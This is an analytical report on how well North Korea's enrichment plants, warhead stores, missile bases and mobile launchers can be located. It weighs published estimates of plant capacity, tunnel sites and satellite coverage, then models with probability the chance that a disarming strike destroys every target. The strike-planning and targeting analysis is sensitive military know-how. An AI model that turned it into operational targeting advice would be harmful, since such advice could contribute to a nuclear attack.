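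Hwang Jin-tae, a professor of North Korean studies at Dongguk University in Seoul, gave The Korea Herald two reasons for doubt. The first was that North Korea would be unlikely to run such a plant in a well-known arms centre that earlier reports had exposed. This is not very convincing, because North Korea was then fitting out a new plant at Yongbyon, the site in the country that foreign analysts watch most closely by satellite. The second was that satellite images showed few structural changes or new security measures. That would count against a large new plant, but much less against centrifuges in an old tunnel. NK Pro, a specialist news service, had found extensive building work in the area in 2025, but much of it appeared to be for drones.

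Chung may have seen unpublished South Korean intelligence. But the source he cited does not support his claim, and his other figures that day were also unusual. He said North Korea had extracted about 16 kg of plutonium in 2025, roughly three times the Institute for Science and International Security's estimate.

In September 2025 Chung said that North Korea had four enrichment facilities, all running every day, according to WKNO's *North Korea unveils a new plant to produce fuel for nuclear weapons*. The IAEA's 2026 reports describe three: the original Yongbyon plant, the new one beside the reprocessing plant, and Kangson. If Chung's fourth facility was Kusong, he must have counted the new Yongbyon plant as running nine months before Kim visited it. If he counted the Kangson annex separately, he was also early, because the IAEA saw signs of operation there only from January 2026. He may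 have defined a facility differently, but he did not publish a list.

The claim has nevertheless spread. In November 2026 an agency report carried by The Korea Times stated that North Korea "is believed to operate" enrichment facilities at Yongbyon, Kangson and Kusong, without attributing the belief to anyone. Someone compiling a target list from press reports would find Kusong listed with two well-established sites and might not realise how little evidence supports its inclusion. The area has real military targets, but bombing it would be a poor way to reduce enrichment unless there is better classified evidence.

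### How much the plants can make

Lair and his two colleagues estimated the capacity of each hall from the number of centrifuges, at 4 SWU per machine a year. For the last row of their list, they assumed that the new extension holds as many centrifuges as the Kangson annex.

| Hall | Completed | Cascades | Centrifuges | HEU, kg a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangson, main hall | 2003 | 24 | 3,936 | 73 |
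| Yongbyon, original plant, first hall | 2010 | 12 | 1,968 | 37 |
| Yongbyon, original plant, second hall | 2013 | 16 | 2,624 | 49 |
| Yongbyon, original plant, annex | 2022 | 12 | 1,968 | 37 |
| Kangson, annex | 2024 | 12 | 1,968 | 37 |
| Yongbyon, new plant | 2026 | 28 | 4,592 | 85 |
| Yongbyon, original plant, extension | 2026, use unconfirmed | 12 | 1,968 | 37 |
| Total | | 116 | 19,024 | 354 |

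Without the extension, Lewis and Lair's total is about 317 kg a year, against VERTIC's estimate of about 375 kg. According to Open Nuclear Network's *Jaewoo Shin for VERTIC*, VERTIC attributes 160 kg of its total to the new plant. That leaves about 215 kg for the older halls, close to Lewis and Lair's 232 kg.

The new plant accounts for the difference. Both teams count 28 cascades, but VERTIC counts about 9,184 centrifuges, twice as many as Lair, or 328 per cascade instead of 164. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as one cascade. In 2010 the North Koreans told Hecker that their 2,000 centrifuges formed six cascades, or more than 330 in each, whereas Lewis and Lair divide about the same number into twelve.

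The floor space supports VERTIC's estimate over Lair's. If both storeys of the new plant extend across the whole central hall, they have about 4,560 square metres of floor. With 9,184 centrifuges, each would have half a square metre, the same as in the Yongbyon hall of 2013. With 4,592, each would have a full square metre, more than in any other North Korean hall that Lair measured. North Korea has packed its machines more tightly since 2010, so it would be odd for its newest plant to have the most space per machine. But the upper floor may be smaller than the lower one, and only part of the building may be full. 38 North's *North Korea’s Expanding Production of Uranium and Conventional Missiles* (2026) cites an expert estimate of 100 to 200 kg a year for the plant, a range that includes VERTIC's figure but not Lair's.

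Actual output of bomb material may be lower, partly because North Korea may use some of the capacity to make fuel for the light-water reactor at Yongbyon or for a future nuclear-powered submarine. The estimates also differ in the enrichment work needed per kilogram of HEU. Lair's totals imply about 215 SWU and VERTIC's about 240, while Habib used 190.

Kim said in June that capacity had more than doubled in five years, which outsiders cannot verify. The halls that Lair dates to before 2021 could make about 159 kg a year. The Yongbyon and Kangson annexes raise this to 232 kg, an increase of less than half. The claim is true only if the new plant is included, and even then Lair's figures give almost exactly a doubling. With VERTIC's estimate of 160 kg for the new plant, the total would be about two and a half times the earlier capacity. Kim's claim could therefore be true without a secret plant,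 though 38 North allows that there may be some that nobody has publicly identified.

An unlocated plant the size of Kangson's main hall would raise VERTIC's total of 375 kg by a fifth, to about 448 kg. One that matched VERTIC's estimate for the new Yongbyon plant would raise it to 535 kg. If an attacker destroyed every published plant, North Korea could still make enough uranium for two or three weapons a year in the smaller case and five or six in the larger, at the IAEA's figure of 25 kg of uranium-235 per weapon. Estimates of national capacity cannot be used to tell whether such a plant exists, because they add up only the plants that analysts already know about. Lair's and VERTIC's estimates for the new Yongbyon plant alone differ by 75 kg, about as much as Kangson's main hall can make.

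Purchases offer a rough independent check. Albright's figures for the buying peaks of 2002–03, 2008 and 2010 add up to parts for roughly 10,500 to 15,000 centrifuges, and he thinks North Korea may have bought parts for several thousand more in between. The halls that existed by the end of 2013 hold about 8,500 in Lair's count. The gap could mean another plant, and in 2018 Albright thought that North Korea might have built two in the early 2000s. But breakage and later use could also account for the whole gap. Thousands of centrifuges broke in Pakistan and Iran, and North Korea could have kept spare parts for the annexes of 2022 and 2024, which hold another 3,900 machines.

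### What North Korea has chosen to show

Much of what outsiders know about these plants came from North Korea itself. In 2010 it showed Hecker a hall that American officials had not publicly identified. Kangson was a disputed site until the photographs of September 2024, after which it was generally accepted. Analysts now estimate capacity from the layouts visible in those photographs and the ones from January 2025. Kim's visit in June 2026 confirmed what satellite analysts had suspected for a year.

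Analysts did better without help in 2025 than they had before 2010, but they recognised the new building largely because it resembled Kangson. The resemblance was persuasive because the 2024 photographs had shown what Kangson was. This kind of comparison works best on plants that North Korea builds to the same pattern, above ground and on empty land. Analysts missed the hall that Hecker visited, which was above ground but inside an old workshop. A plant in a tunnel or a converted factory, as proposed for Kusong, might have no 95-metre hall, no new walls and no visible cooling units.

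North Korea probably gains from showing its enrichment plants. It wants other governments to accept it as a nuclear-armed state, and pictures of a new centrifuge hall make its threats to expand its arsenal more believable. The pictures also revealed little about where the plants are, because foreign analysts had already published the locations of both buildings it apparently showed in September 2024 and June 2026. State media have released no pictures of an enrichment plant that analysts could not match to a known building. North Korea may have no other plants, or it may be showing only those it no longer expects to keep secret.

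## Locating warheads, missile bases and mobile launchers

Unlike an enrichment plant, warheads and mobile launchers can be moved after analysts have found them. A lorry can take a finished warhead out of its store overnight, and crews drive mobile launchers away from their bases when they expect an attack. To destroy these weapons, an attacker has to know where they are on the day of the strike, and a location that was correct a year earlier may be useless.

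### The reported warhead store at Yongdok-tong

The most specific public claim about warhead storage comes from a 2020 book by Ankit Panda, an American specialist on nuclear forces. He wrote that in late 2017 US intelligence believed North Korea kept its finished warheads and their fissile cores at a single underground site, Yongdok-tong (also spelled Yongdok-dong), the explosives test site near Kumchang-ri. In 2021 an American intelligence official told CNN that the agencies suspected warheads were stored there and believed the site was still in use, but did not say it was the only storage site.

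CSIS's *Yongdok-tong Nuclear High Explosives Test Facility* covers three places there where sources have reported a tunnel entrance:

- At the southern end, crews cut into a hillside at some point between March 2002 and April 2010 and put up two arched steel sheds, which sources took for entrances. In 2020 North Korea replaced them with a retaining wall and one large building. A United Nations panel that monitored sanctions said in 2023 that it believed there was an entrance here.
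- At the top of a side valley, CSIS found no sign of tunnelling and thought the place looked like a small quarry.
- East of the outdoor test area there does seem to be a tunnel, but the small heap of waste rock suggests a minor one, for storage or for underground explosive tests.

Only the southern location is a serious candidate for a national warhead store, and CSIS had doubts about it. No available image showed spoil heaps, digging equipment or heavy vehicle tracks. The new building stands 1.5 metres from the retaining wall, but North Korea rarely builds directly in front of a military tunnel. Its important tunnels also nearly always have a second entrance, and nobody has found one here. CSIS did not consider these objections decisive, partly because a building over the entrance would hide lorries as they loaded. The American assessment may also rest on intercepted messages or human sources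 that are not public.

CSIS found it implausible that Yongdok-tong was the only warhead store. North Korea's missile units are spread across remote mountains, and CSIS thought they would need a few stores around the country to be ready quickly. This argument rests on what would make military sense and doesn't identify a second store. A leader who worried about theft or a coup might accept slower preparation to keep every warhead under one trusted guard.

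The evidence for the other reported stores is weak. Yi Chung-kuk, a defector who had worked in the army's nuclear and chemical defence bureau, wrote that his superior told staff in 1993 that tunnels along the Kuryong River at Yongbyon held nuclear weapons. 38 North found tunnels beside that river, but the superior was trying to reassure worried subordinates, and Yi also claimed that North Korea had tested nuclear weapons in Russia and Ukraine in 1992, which nobody has confirmed. Yi Chun-son, apparently the same defector who linked the Kumchang-ri tunnels to a secret uranium mill, described a store in a valley near Anju, but CSIS found that the land between the two towns he named was fairly flat, with no notable valleys. In 2005 a South Korean source placed a store in a town 600 metres from Punggye-ri, probably confusing it with the nuclear test site.

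If Panda's account was right and still holds, an attacker could reach every finished warhead at one site, but it would have to strike before the warheads left and destroy a chamber whose depth and layout are not public. If there were other stores all along, the same attack would leave North Korea with some of its warheads and a strong reason to use them. The attacker might not realise that any warheads were left, since it would have destroyed the store it was aiming at.

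The assessment could also have been correct in 2017 but be outdated now. North Korea has since enlarged its arsenal and, if Kim's claim is accurate, more than doubled its enrichment capacity. It has known since at least 2020 that the site's suspected role was public, which gave it a reason to move warheads elsewhere.

### Missile bases

Missile units have permanent bases, which are much easier to find than warheads. Joseph Bermudez, the main author of CSIS's reports on the bases, began studying North Korea's missile forces in 1985 and has interviewed defectors and officials from many countries. By 2018 press reports and defectors had named more than 65 places as ballistic missile bases. CSIS cut the list to between 15 and 20. Some of the others were anti-aircraft, coastal defence or rocket artillery sites, and many were duplicates. Sinpung-dong, a base in the north-west, had probably appeared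 in the press under eight names, including those of neighbouring towns and counties.

CSIS describes three belts of bases. The belt 50 to 90 kilometres north of the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ) mostly has short-range missiles aimed at South Korea. The next belt, up to 150 kilometres from the DMZ, has medium-range missiles that can reach Japan. The mountains further north have the longest-range missiles.

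The bases look little like American or Russian ones. A typical base has a headquarters, barracks and greenhouses scattered along a dead-end valley, with few paved roads. CSIS identifies them by features that an ordinary army camp would not need:

- Tunnels shelter the launchers and missiles. Sakkanmol, 85 kilometres north of the DMZ, has seven entrances, according to CSIS's *Changes at North Korean Missile Operating Bases*. Sangnam-ni in the north-east has six, though builders may have abandoned two of them.
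- Hardened drive-through shelters, which CSIS calls checkout facilities, let crews arm, fuel and check a missile under cover. The launcher drives in at one end and out at the other.

A drive-through building alone does not show that a site is a ballistic missile base. In July 2026 Jacob Bogle identified 21 new ones near the DMZ, according to Radio Free Asia's *North Korean buildings near DMZ could be rocket infrastructure, experts say* (2026). They were probably for rocket artillery, although Kal-gol, a nearby ballistic missile base, has similar structures.

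CSIS published its most recent base report, on Sinpung-dong, in August 2025. The base lies 27 kilometres from the Chinese border in a valley where satellite images from 1984 and 1995 show only farming and logging. Construction began around 2004, and the base was working by 2014. Its two concrete drive-through shelters each measure about 35 by 17 metres and are covered with soil and planted with trees. The main tunnel has two entrances, each 5.5 metres wide, that are 258 metres apart. CSIS thinks the tunnel is considerably longer than that and has side galleries. Trees now cover the entrances and shelters, so winter images are the best way to find them. Analysts could locate them confidently because they had images of the construction.

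Even so, CSIS could not explain two open structures with earth banks in the valley, each about the right size for an intercontinental missile launcher. Analysts first took them for tunnel entrances and then for protected launch positions. The structures have not changed since 2014 and may be unfinished warehouses.

CSIS had located 15 of an estimated 20 bases by July 2026, up from 13 in November 2018, and had published detailed reports on nine. The previous report, in November 2024, covered Yongnim, another northern base. The estimated total is less certain than the count. In 2018 the estimate of 15 to 20 covered only operating bases. The Yongnim report applied it to "operational or abandoned" bases, and the Sinpung-dong report also included maintenance and storage sites. CSIS may have found every base if the true number is 15, but a quarter remain unlocated if it is 20. The estimate also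 relies on much the same interviews and images as the list of located bases, so both would omit a base that no informant mentioned and no analyst noticed.

Locating a base does not settle which missiles it holds. CSIS preliminarily estimates that Sinpung-dong has six to nine intercontinental missiles, either the Hwasong-15 or the Hwasong-18, based on the size of the base and how it believes such units are organised. If nine were there, the DIA's national count of ten or fewer would leave at most one across Yongnim, Hoejung-ni and Yusang-ni, which CSIS or its sources have also linked to such missiles. Some of these units probably have fewer missiles than they were designed for, or have shorter-range types. An attacker who could not tell which bases held intercontinental missiles would have to treat all four as if they did.

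### The 2018 dispute over the bases

CSIS published its first base report, on Sakkanmol, five months after Kim and Trump met in Singapore in June 2018. David Sanger, whose New York Times story had made Kumchang-ri public twenty years earlier, covered the report under a headline containing the words "a Great Deception". He wrote that North Korea had offered to dismantle one launch site while improving more than a dozen other bases.

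The Nation's *How ‘The New York Times’ Deceived the Public on North Korea*, an openly hostile opinion piece, collects much of the criticism and also attacks CSIS for taking money from arms companies. The satellite images in the CSIS report dated from 29 March 2018, before the summit, so they could not show what North Korea had done since. Leon Sigal, a former member of the New York Times editorial board, noted that CSIS had seen only minor changes at Sakkanmol since 2011. The political scientist Vipin Narang called the report excellent but said that Kim had never offered to stop making missiles, so there was no deal to violate. South Korea's presidential spokesman made the same point. Jeffrey Lewis, quoted on the website of CNAS, a Washington think tank, said Kim was keeping a promise "to mass produce nuclear weapons".

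The New York Times replied that it stood by its story, which it said was based on satellite images that experts had analysed. Victor Cha, a co-author of the report, had told Sanger that work at the bases was continuing and that he feared Trump would accept a bad deal. He also asked how South Korea could defend undisclosed missile bases.

North Korea had never promised to give up the bases, so the critics were right that "deception" was the wrong word. But work did continue, as Cha said. Crews finished a large new building at Sakkanmol between 2018 and 2019 and rebuilt much of the headquarters area in 2023, although CSIS saw no significant change around the tunnels.

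How much governments already knew was the more useful part of the dispute for an attacker. Sanger himself wrote that American intelligence agencies had long known about the network. Trump said "We fully know about the sites being discussed", and the South Korean spokesman said military satellites supplied far more detail than commercial ones. Both officials wanted to protect the talks and had reason to play down the news. But South Korea's military had publicly named Sakkanmol as the source of a missile launch in March 2016, so at least that base was not secret. American intelligence agencies may well know about the bases missing from CSIS's list.

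### How a launcher hides, moves and fires

Even a complete list of bases would not locate the launchers during a war. CSIS has pieced together how North Korean units would probably operate if they expected an attack:

1. The launcher leaves its tunnel and drives to the base's checkout shelter, where crews load, arm, fuel and check the missile as needed.
2. It leaves for another tunnel away from the base, or for a launch site that surveyors have already measured. The site may be no more than a wide spot in a road.
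3. It waits for orders, then sets up and fires. A launcher with a liquid-fuel missile needs about 30 minutes from arriving at the site to starting to drive away.
4. It moves to a different site or tunnel and meets a support group, which brings new missiles, warheads, fuel and a crane. Then the cycle starts again.

If an attack came without warning, the launcher could fire from inside the base and return to its tunnel.

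CSIS expects the launchers at Sinpung-dong to leave the base and meet separate units carrying the warheads, so bombing the base in peacetime might destroy launchers but no warheads. The meeting would require messages and extra vehicles, which could reveal its location. But by then North Korea would be preparing to fire, leaving the attacker very little time.

CSIS notes that attacking the support group would do more to stop a unit from fighting than destroying one launcher, because the group is essential for reloading. That would matter in a long war with conventional missiles, but a disarming strike has to stop the first missile, which is already on the launcher.

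Solid-fuel missiles spend less time in the open before launch because they are fuelled at the factory, so crews do not have to pump in liquid fuel near the launch site. They also need fewer vehicles to travel with the launcher. CSIS is uncertain whether the missiles at Sinpung-dong are the liquid-fuel Hwasong-15 or the solid-fuel Hwasong-18, so it is also unclear how long the launchers there would be exposed. In early 2026 North Korea tested a new solid-fuel engine and claimed that it was about 20 per cent more powerful than the one it had shown in 2025. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, thought the engine was probably for an intercontinental missile and meant to carry heavier payloads, possibly several warheads, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea reportedly razes towns near main missile launch site*.

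Nobody has published a reliable total for the launchers. The published figures for individual types add up to roughly 160, but they leave out most of the newer short-range missiles, many of which use solid fuel. Even the largest figure, Kristensen and Korda's for the Hwasong-7, is uncertain, since the US Air Force's intelligence centre had earlier estimated fewer than 100.

### The argument that launchers can now be found

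For most of the nuclear age, governments assumed that an attacker could not find mobile missiles. Using North Korea as their example, Lieber and Press (2017) argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* that better sensors were making this less true.

The main tool for finding mobile launchers is radar that works at night and through cloud, so darkness and bad weather protect launchers less than they used to. Older radar satellites could not detect moving vehicles, but newer processing methods can, and can also measure their speed and direction. A civilian satellite can already scan a strip about 150 kilometres wide and detect a moving vehicle the size of a truck. A strip centred on a missile base would cover all the roads within two hours' drive.

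Lieber and Press then calculated how much of North Korea's road network such sensors could see:

- A radar satellite passing within 1,500 kilometres of the peninsula has, on average, a clear view of 90 per cent of the roads. Each satellite makes about 2.5 such passes a day. If the United States and its allies shared their satellites, the gap between passes could be as short as 24 minutes.
- Four large drones circling 80 kilometres outside North Korea could continuously watch 54 per cent of the roads. Mountains and distance would hide the rest.
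- Four stealthy drones inside the country, each with up to five minutes to get into position, could inspect vehicles on 84 per cent of the roads. Together with the outside drones they would cover 97 per cent.

The satellites and outside drones would detect possible launchers, and the stealthy drones would then inspect them. Before any war, years of satellite images would help analysts learn the patrol routes and habits of the missile units.

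Lieber and Press also point out that a country that hides its weapons may not notice when its concealment has failed. North Korea could go on dispersing its launchers to sites the Americans had already mapped. Launchers are fragile, so most of the difficulty in destroying one is finding it.

### What the road figures leave out

Lieber and Press's percentages measure the share of roads that a sensor can see. The chance of finding a launcher is lower, because launchers spend much of their time off the road. Extra satellite passes do not help find a launcher that is underground, and the percentages exclude North Korea's launches from railways, submarines and lakes.

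The gap between satellite passes matters more when launches are faster. Suppose satellites pass exactly every 24 minutes and each can see 90 per cent of launch sites. They would have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a liquid-fuel launcher that stood in the open for 30 minutes. If a bomb or missile took 15 minutes to arrive after a pass, the chance of detecting the launcher early enough to hit it would be about 56 per cent. For a solid-fuel launcher exposed for only ten minutes, an illustrative figure, the chance of detection falls to about 38 per cent, and the weapon would arrive too late unless a drone had followed the launcher. Actual passes are unevenly spaced, and Lieber and Press accept that crews who knew the satellites' orbits could move between passes. They add that a 24-minute gap leaves little margin for error.

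North Korea's mountains help it most where its most important missiles are. Lieber and Press expected drones flying outside its territory to push launchers into the north-central part of the country. CSIS places the longest-range missiles in much the same area, in the northern mountains. To watch the roads there continuously, the United States would need stealthy drones that could survive over North Korean territory. Lieber and Press concede that such drones are vulnerable to air defences, especially if they have to fly high to search a large area.

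Radar can show that a vehicle is the size of a truck, but not that it is a launcher, so ordinary lorries would act as decoys without North Korea having to build any. If, hypothetically, 5,000 lorries were on the road and each inspection took five minutes, four drones could check 48 vehicles an hour and would need more than four days to check them all. Analysts could shorten the search a great deal by following only vehicles that had left a known missile base, which is one reason a complete list of bases is useful. Dummy launchers leaving the same bases would lengthen the search again. Coalition aircraft had similar trouble when they hunted Iraq's Scud launchers in 1991.

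The National Interest's *North Korea's Tunnel Network Is Impressive (But Not Invulnerable)* proposes using satellites to watch the roads that can take missile launchers. This should work best against intercontinental missiles, whose huge launchers need wide bends and strong bridges. North Korea built three new concrete bridges inside the Sinpung-dong base between 2018 and 2021. Short-range launchers can use many more roads and hide in ordinary sheds.

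Lieber and Press make a good case that North Korea could not drive its launchers around freely in a war, but their figures don't show that an attacker could find all of them. An attacker would have the best chance in a surprise attack, while most launchers were still in tunnels at bases it had located. During a crisis, when a government is most likely to consider a disarming strike, the launchers would probably have left those bases.

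### Newer satellites and image analysis

Allied governments have more radar satellites than they did when Lieber and Press made their calculation. South Korea launched the last of five military reconnaissance satellites in November 2025, and four of them carry radar. At 2.5 passes a day each, those four would shorten a 24-minute gap between passes to about 21 minutes. Larger American constellations could shorten it much further, but the United States does not publish what its satellites can detect or how quickly commanders receive the data.

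North Korea's five-year plan, announced in February 2026, includes anti-satellite weapons and more spy satellites, according to The Straits Times. Lieber and Press had considered Russian and Chinese anti-satellite weapons a limit on their method, and North Korean ones would add to that problem. Even jamming a few satellites at the right moment could give launcher crews time to fire.

More satellites also produce more images than people can examine, so analysts increasingly need software to sort them. A program that could reliably tell a launcher from a lorry would remove much of the delay in sending drones to look. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), a report by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, describes the programs that beat human champions at chess and Go as "exemplars", meaning limited demonstrations that something is feasible. Those games are an imperfect guide to missile hunting,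 because both players can see the whole board. Software can compare thousands of images of a valley and detect a new track or a fresh cut in a hillside, but it cannot recognise a launcher that no sensor has recorded. It would also have few pictures of North Korean launchers in the field to learn from, and many of the available pictures come from parades and from launches that state media chose to show.

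## Estimating how much is missing and the chance of destroying it all

A target list built from satellite images, purchase records and defectors' accounts would probably have gaps and might contain mistakes. Simple probability shows how much these gaps and mistakes would matter. Nobody has published measured values for North Korea, so the numbers in the worked examples are illustrative unless they come from a named source.

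### The chance of destroying every target

Suppose an attacker has the same probability, p, of finding and destroying each target, and the outcome at one target does not affect the others. The chance of destroying two targets is p × p, and the chance of destroying all N is pᴺ. On average, N × (1 − p) targets survive.

With 20 targets and p = 0.95, the attacker would miss one target on average, but the chance of missing none would be only 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent. With p = 0.99, that chance rises to 82 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance, p has to be about 0.995, or no more than one failure in 190 targets.

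| Targets | Chance of destroying all, p = 0.95 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 | Failure rate needed for a 90 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 98% | 1 in 190 |
| 50 | 8% | 61% | 95% | 1 in 475 |
| 150 | under 0.1% | 22% | 86% | 1 in 1,400 |
| 250 | under 0.1% | 8% | 78% | 1 in 2,400 |

The larger totals are plausible for North Korea. Estimates of its arsenal run from about 50 to 150 warheads, and Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, has said that the country may have as many as 250 mobile launchers, some of them able to fire nuclear missiles. When p is close to 1, the chance of destroying every target depends almost entirely on the average number that survive. If that average is one, the chance is a little over a third, whether there are 20 targets or 250. For a 90 per cent chance, the average must be only about 0.1.

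No intelligence agency could show from experience that it fails in fewer than one in 190 cases, because doing so with the usual 95 per cent confidence would require about 570 checked cases without a failure.

The probability p is the product of the chance of locating a target and the chance of destroying it once located. An attacker can usually improve the chance of destruction by using more weapons. If one bomb destroys a located target 80 per cent of the time, three bombs that fail independently will destroy it 99 per cent of the time. Extra bombs do not help against a target that nobody has located. With 20 targets and a 95 per cent chance of locating each, the chance of total success cannot exceed 36 per cent, however many bombs the attacker has. Location has historically been the weaker factor for mobile launchers and submarines, according to a review published by H-Diplo/ISSF, an online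 forum for scholars of international security. For deep tunnels, the weaker factor is often destruction.

South Korea hopes to make up for missed launchers with missile defence. *Conventional Counterforce Dilemmas* (Bowers and Hiim, 2021) describes its plan to combine pre-emptive strikes on North Korean launchers, known as Kill Chain, with layers of interceptors. Suppose strikes destroy each of 20 launchers with probability 0.95, each survivor fires one missile, and the interceptors stop 80 per cent of missiles. The chance that a given launcher lands a missile is then 0.05 × 0.2, or 1 per cent, and the chance that none does is 82 per cent. If the interceptors stop only half, the chance that no missile lands falls to 60 per cent. But surviving launchers could reload, and Bowers and Hiim write that North Korea is already making its missiles harder to find and intercept.

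### Shared sites and shared assumptions

In practice, targets are not independent, most obviously because several weapons may be in the same place, as American intelligence reportedly believed of the warheads at Yongdok-tong in 2017. If 20 warheads are in one store, and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying it, the chance of total success is 95 per cent instead of 36. The average number of survivors is still one, but now it comes from a 5 per cent chance that all 20 survive. If the attacker is also only 70 per cent sure that this is the right store, the chance of success drops to about two in three, and in the remaining third of cases North Korea keeps every warhead.

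Basing many judgements on the same assumption has a similar effect. Suppose planners believe they know every exit from the tunnels at the missile bases, and this belief is 90 per cent likely to be right. If it is, they destroy each of 20 targets with probability 0.99. If it is wrong, the probability falls to 0.5 for each target.

- The true chance of total success is 0.9 × 82 per cent, or 74 per cent, because success is practically impossible if the belief is wrong.
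- Planners who forget their doubt about the exits will calculate 82 per cent, which is too high.
- Planners who spread the doubt evenly over the targets will use an average p of 0.94 and calculate 30 per cent, which is far too low.

Better bombs cannot raise the true figure above 90 per cent, because the belief about the tunnels may be wrong. If it is, about ten targets will survive together.

A strike on one target can also make the others harder to hit. If the first ten launchers each have a 95 per cent chance of being destroyed, but the explosions alert the crews of the other ten and lower the chance for each of those launchers to 80 per cent, the chance of destroying all 20 is about 6 per cent.

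### Counting the sites that nobody has listed

The calculations so far have taken the number of targets as given. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, tagging and releasing them, and later taking another catch. If a fifth of the second catch has tags, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) gives the simplest formula, the Lincoln–Petersen estimator, which multiplies the sizes of the two samples and divides by the number of items in both. Software engineers have used the same method to estimate how many faults remain in a large program.

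Two separate lists of sites can replace the two catches. Suppose one has 12 sites, the other has 10, and eight sites appear on both. The first list contains eight of the second list's ten sites, or 80 per cent. If it also contains 80 per cent of all sites, the total is 12 ÷ 0.8, or 15. The two lists together name 14 different sites, so one site is missing from both.

With so few sites, the estimate depends heavily on matching the entries correctly. If analysts had mistaken two different sites for one, the true overlap would be seven and the estimate would rise to about 17, with two sites missing. An overlap of six would give 20, with four missing. Matching is difficult in North Korea, where one missile base had probably appeared in the press under eight names.

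A more serious problem is that two lists drawn from the same satellite images overlap too much. Suppose 15 sites are visible from above and another five are hidden in ordinary factories. Two analysts who independently spot 80 per cent and 67 per cent of the visible sites would list 12 and 10, with eight in common, as in the example. The formula would again give 15, the number of visible sites, whether there were five hidden sites or 50.

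Collecting more data doesn't remove this error. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) simulates three lists. Items on the first list had a 60 per cent chance of being on the second, and other items had a 50 per cent chance. The lists together covered 87.5 per cent of the population, but a method that treated the first two as independent estimated the coverage at 95.4 per cent, even with a million samples. If there were 40 sites, the lists would include 35, and the method would estimate that fewer than two were missing instead of five.

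Assuming that every item is equally easy to find can also bias the estimated total "in arbitrary ways", according to *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024). Statisticians have developed corrections that use extra information about each entry, as in *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), a study of deaths in the Gaza conflict. But two lists alone do not contain enough information to measure how far they depend on each other. *Estimating the number of entities with vacancies using administrative and online data* (2021) shows this for one model of dependent lists, which has more unknowns than the data can determine.

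Lists can also overlap too little, which makes the estimated total too large. This would happen if research groups preferred to publish sites their rivals had not covered.

A better estimate for North Korea would need lists from unrelated sources, such as one from defectors and one from satellites. The CSIS list cannot serve as a second, independent one because CSIS used images to check bases that defectors and the press had named.

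### An estimate of missing bomb material

The method has at least one published use in arms control. In *Estimating the Amount of Nuclear Weapon-usable Material Outside Government Control* (2017), Stanev and Fetter applied it to 21 publicly reported seizures of plutonium or highly enriched uranium between 1992 and 2015, totalling 19.72 kg. They counted two seizures from the same original source as a capture and a recapture. Assuming there was one such pair, they estimated that about 105 items had been in circulation, with a standard error of about 70. With no such pair, the formula would have given an infinite total.

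They assume that every source supplies at least two smuggling attempts and that laboratories can tell when two seized samples came from the same source. They call both assumptions highly questionable and add that the estimate will be too high if either is wrong. The estimate's error is so large that it does little more than show that some material is probably missing.

Their treatment of weight is more useful for thinking about hidden sites. The average seizure weighed 0.95 kg and none exceeded 5 kg, but smugglers may still have moved larger amounts. Stanev and Fetter used Alan Turing and Irving Good's rule, which uses the share of things seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next one will be of a kind never seen before. This gave a chance of about 9.5 per cent that an item weighed more than 5 kg, compared with 0.2 per cent from a simple curve fitted to the seizures. The higher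 chance more than doubled their best estimate, from about 80 kg to 180 kg. Adding a less well-documented Russian case from 1998, involving 18.5 kg, raised it to 230 kg.

North Korea presumably tries hardest to hide what it values most, so one missing site could matter more than several on the list. An attacker who assumes that the missing sites resemble the listed ones would make the mistake that Stanev and Fetter were correcting.

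### What a failed search is worth

After a failed search, the odds that a plant exists equal the odds before the search multiplied by the probability that the search would have missed it. This follows from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

Suppose analysts begin with even odds that a hidden plant exists. A search that would find an existing plant 30 per cent of the time would miss it 70 per cent of the time, so finding nothing lowers the odds to 0.7 to 1, a probability of about 41 per cent. If the search would find an existing plant 90 per cent of the time, finding nothing lowers the odds to 0.1 to 1, a probability of about 9 per cent.

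Three independent searches that each had a 30 per cent chance of success but found nothing would lower the probability to about 26 per cent. But if the plant is in a tunnel and all three searches use satellite photographs of buildings, the second and third searches add almost no information, so the probability should stay near 41 per cent.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), a mathematical model of a country hiding a weapons programme, uses the more optimistic figure. It takes the IAEA's target of detecting about 90 per cent of significant diversions of nuclear material and infers that inspectors would miss about 10 per cent of undeclared enrichment. The inference is weak because inspectors can measure the material at a declared plant but must first find an undeclared one. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023),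 the IAEA has no similarly comprehensive process of its own for finding undeclared facilities and depends on tips from intelligence agencies. For countries that have accepted only basic inspection agreements, it does not report that such facilities are absent, which is the right policy because a weak search proves little.

North Korea's record also points to a detection rate well below 90 per cent. Outside analysts clearly recognised only one of its three published enrichment plants before North Korea showed the interior. The real rate may be lower still, because this sample excludes any plant that remains hidden.

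### What an alarm is worth

When a search reports a plant, analysts should multiply the odds that one exists by the chance of an alarm if it does, divided by the chance of an alarm if it doesn't. Suppose both searches raise a false alarm 10 per cent of the time when there is no plant. Starting from even odds, an alarm from the weaker search raises the odds to 3 to 1 (75 per cent), and one from the better search raises them to 9 to 1 (90 per cent). If the weaker search raised false alarms 30 per cent of the time, its alarm would leave the odds unchanged, because it would be equally common with and without a plant.

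Even odds are far too high a starting estimate for a particular tunnel. If one tunnel in 100 contains a nuclear plant, an alarm from the better search raises the probability only to about 8 per cent. To be 90 per cent sure, analysts would need evidence almost 900 times as likely at a nuclear site as at an ordinary one. The evidence at Kumchang-ri, which was a false alarm, was far weaker than that.

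Detector operators must trade missed plants against false alarms. *SNIF* (2010) describes this trade-off for a proposed neutrino detector that would look for secret reactors. Other reactors and natural sources produce a background count, and the operators would report a secret reactor only when the count exceeded that background by a set margin. They would choose the margin based on the false-alarm rate they were willing to accept.

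- If the operators accept false alarms 5 per cent of the time, they detect the reactor 64 per cent of the time. Starting from even odds, an alarm makes the reactor 93 per cent likely, and no alarm leaves it 28 per cent likely.
- If they accept false alarms only 1 per cent of the time, they detect it 37 per cent of the time. An alarm then makes it 97 per cent likely, but no alarm leaves it 39 per cent likely.

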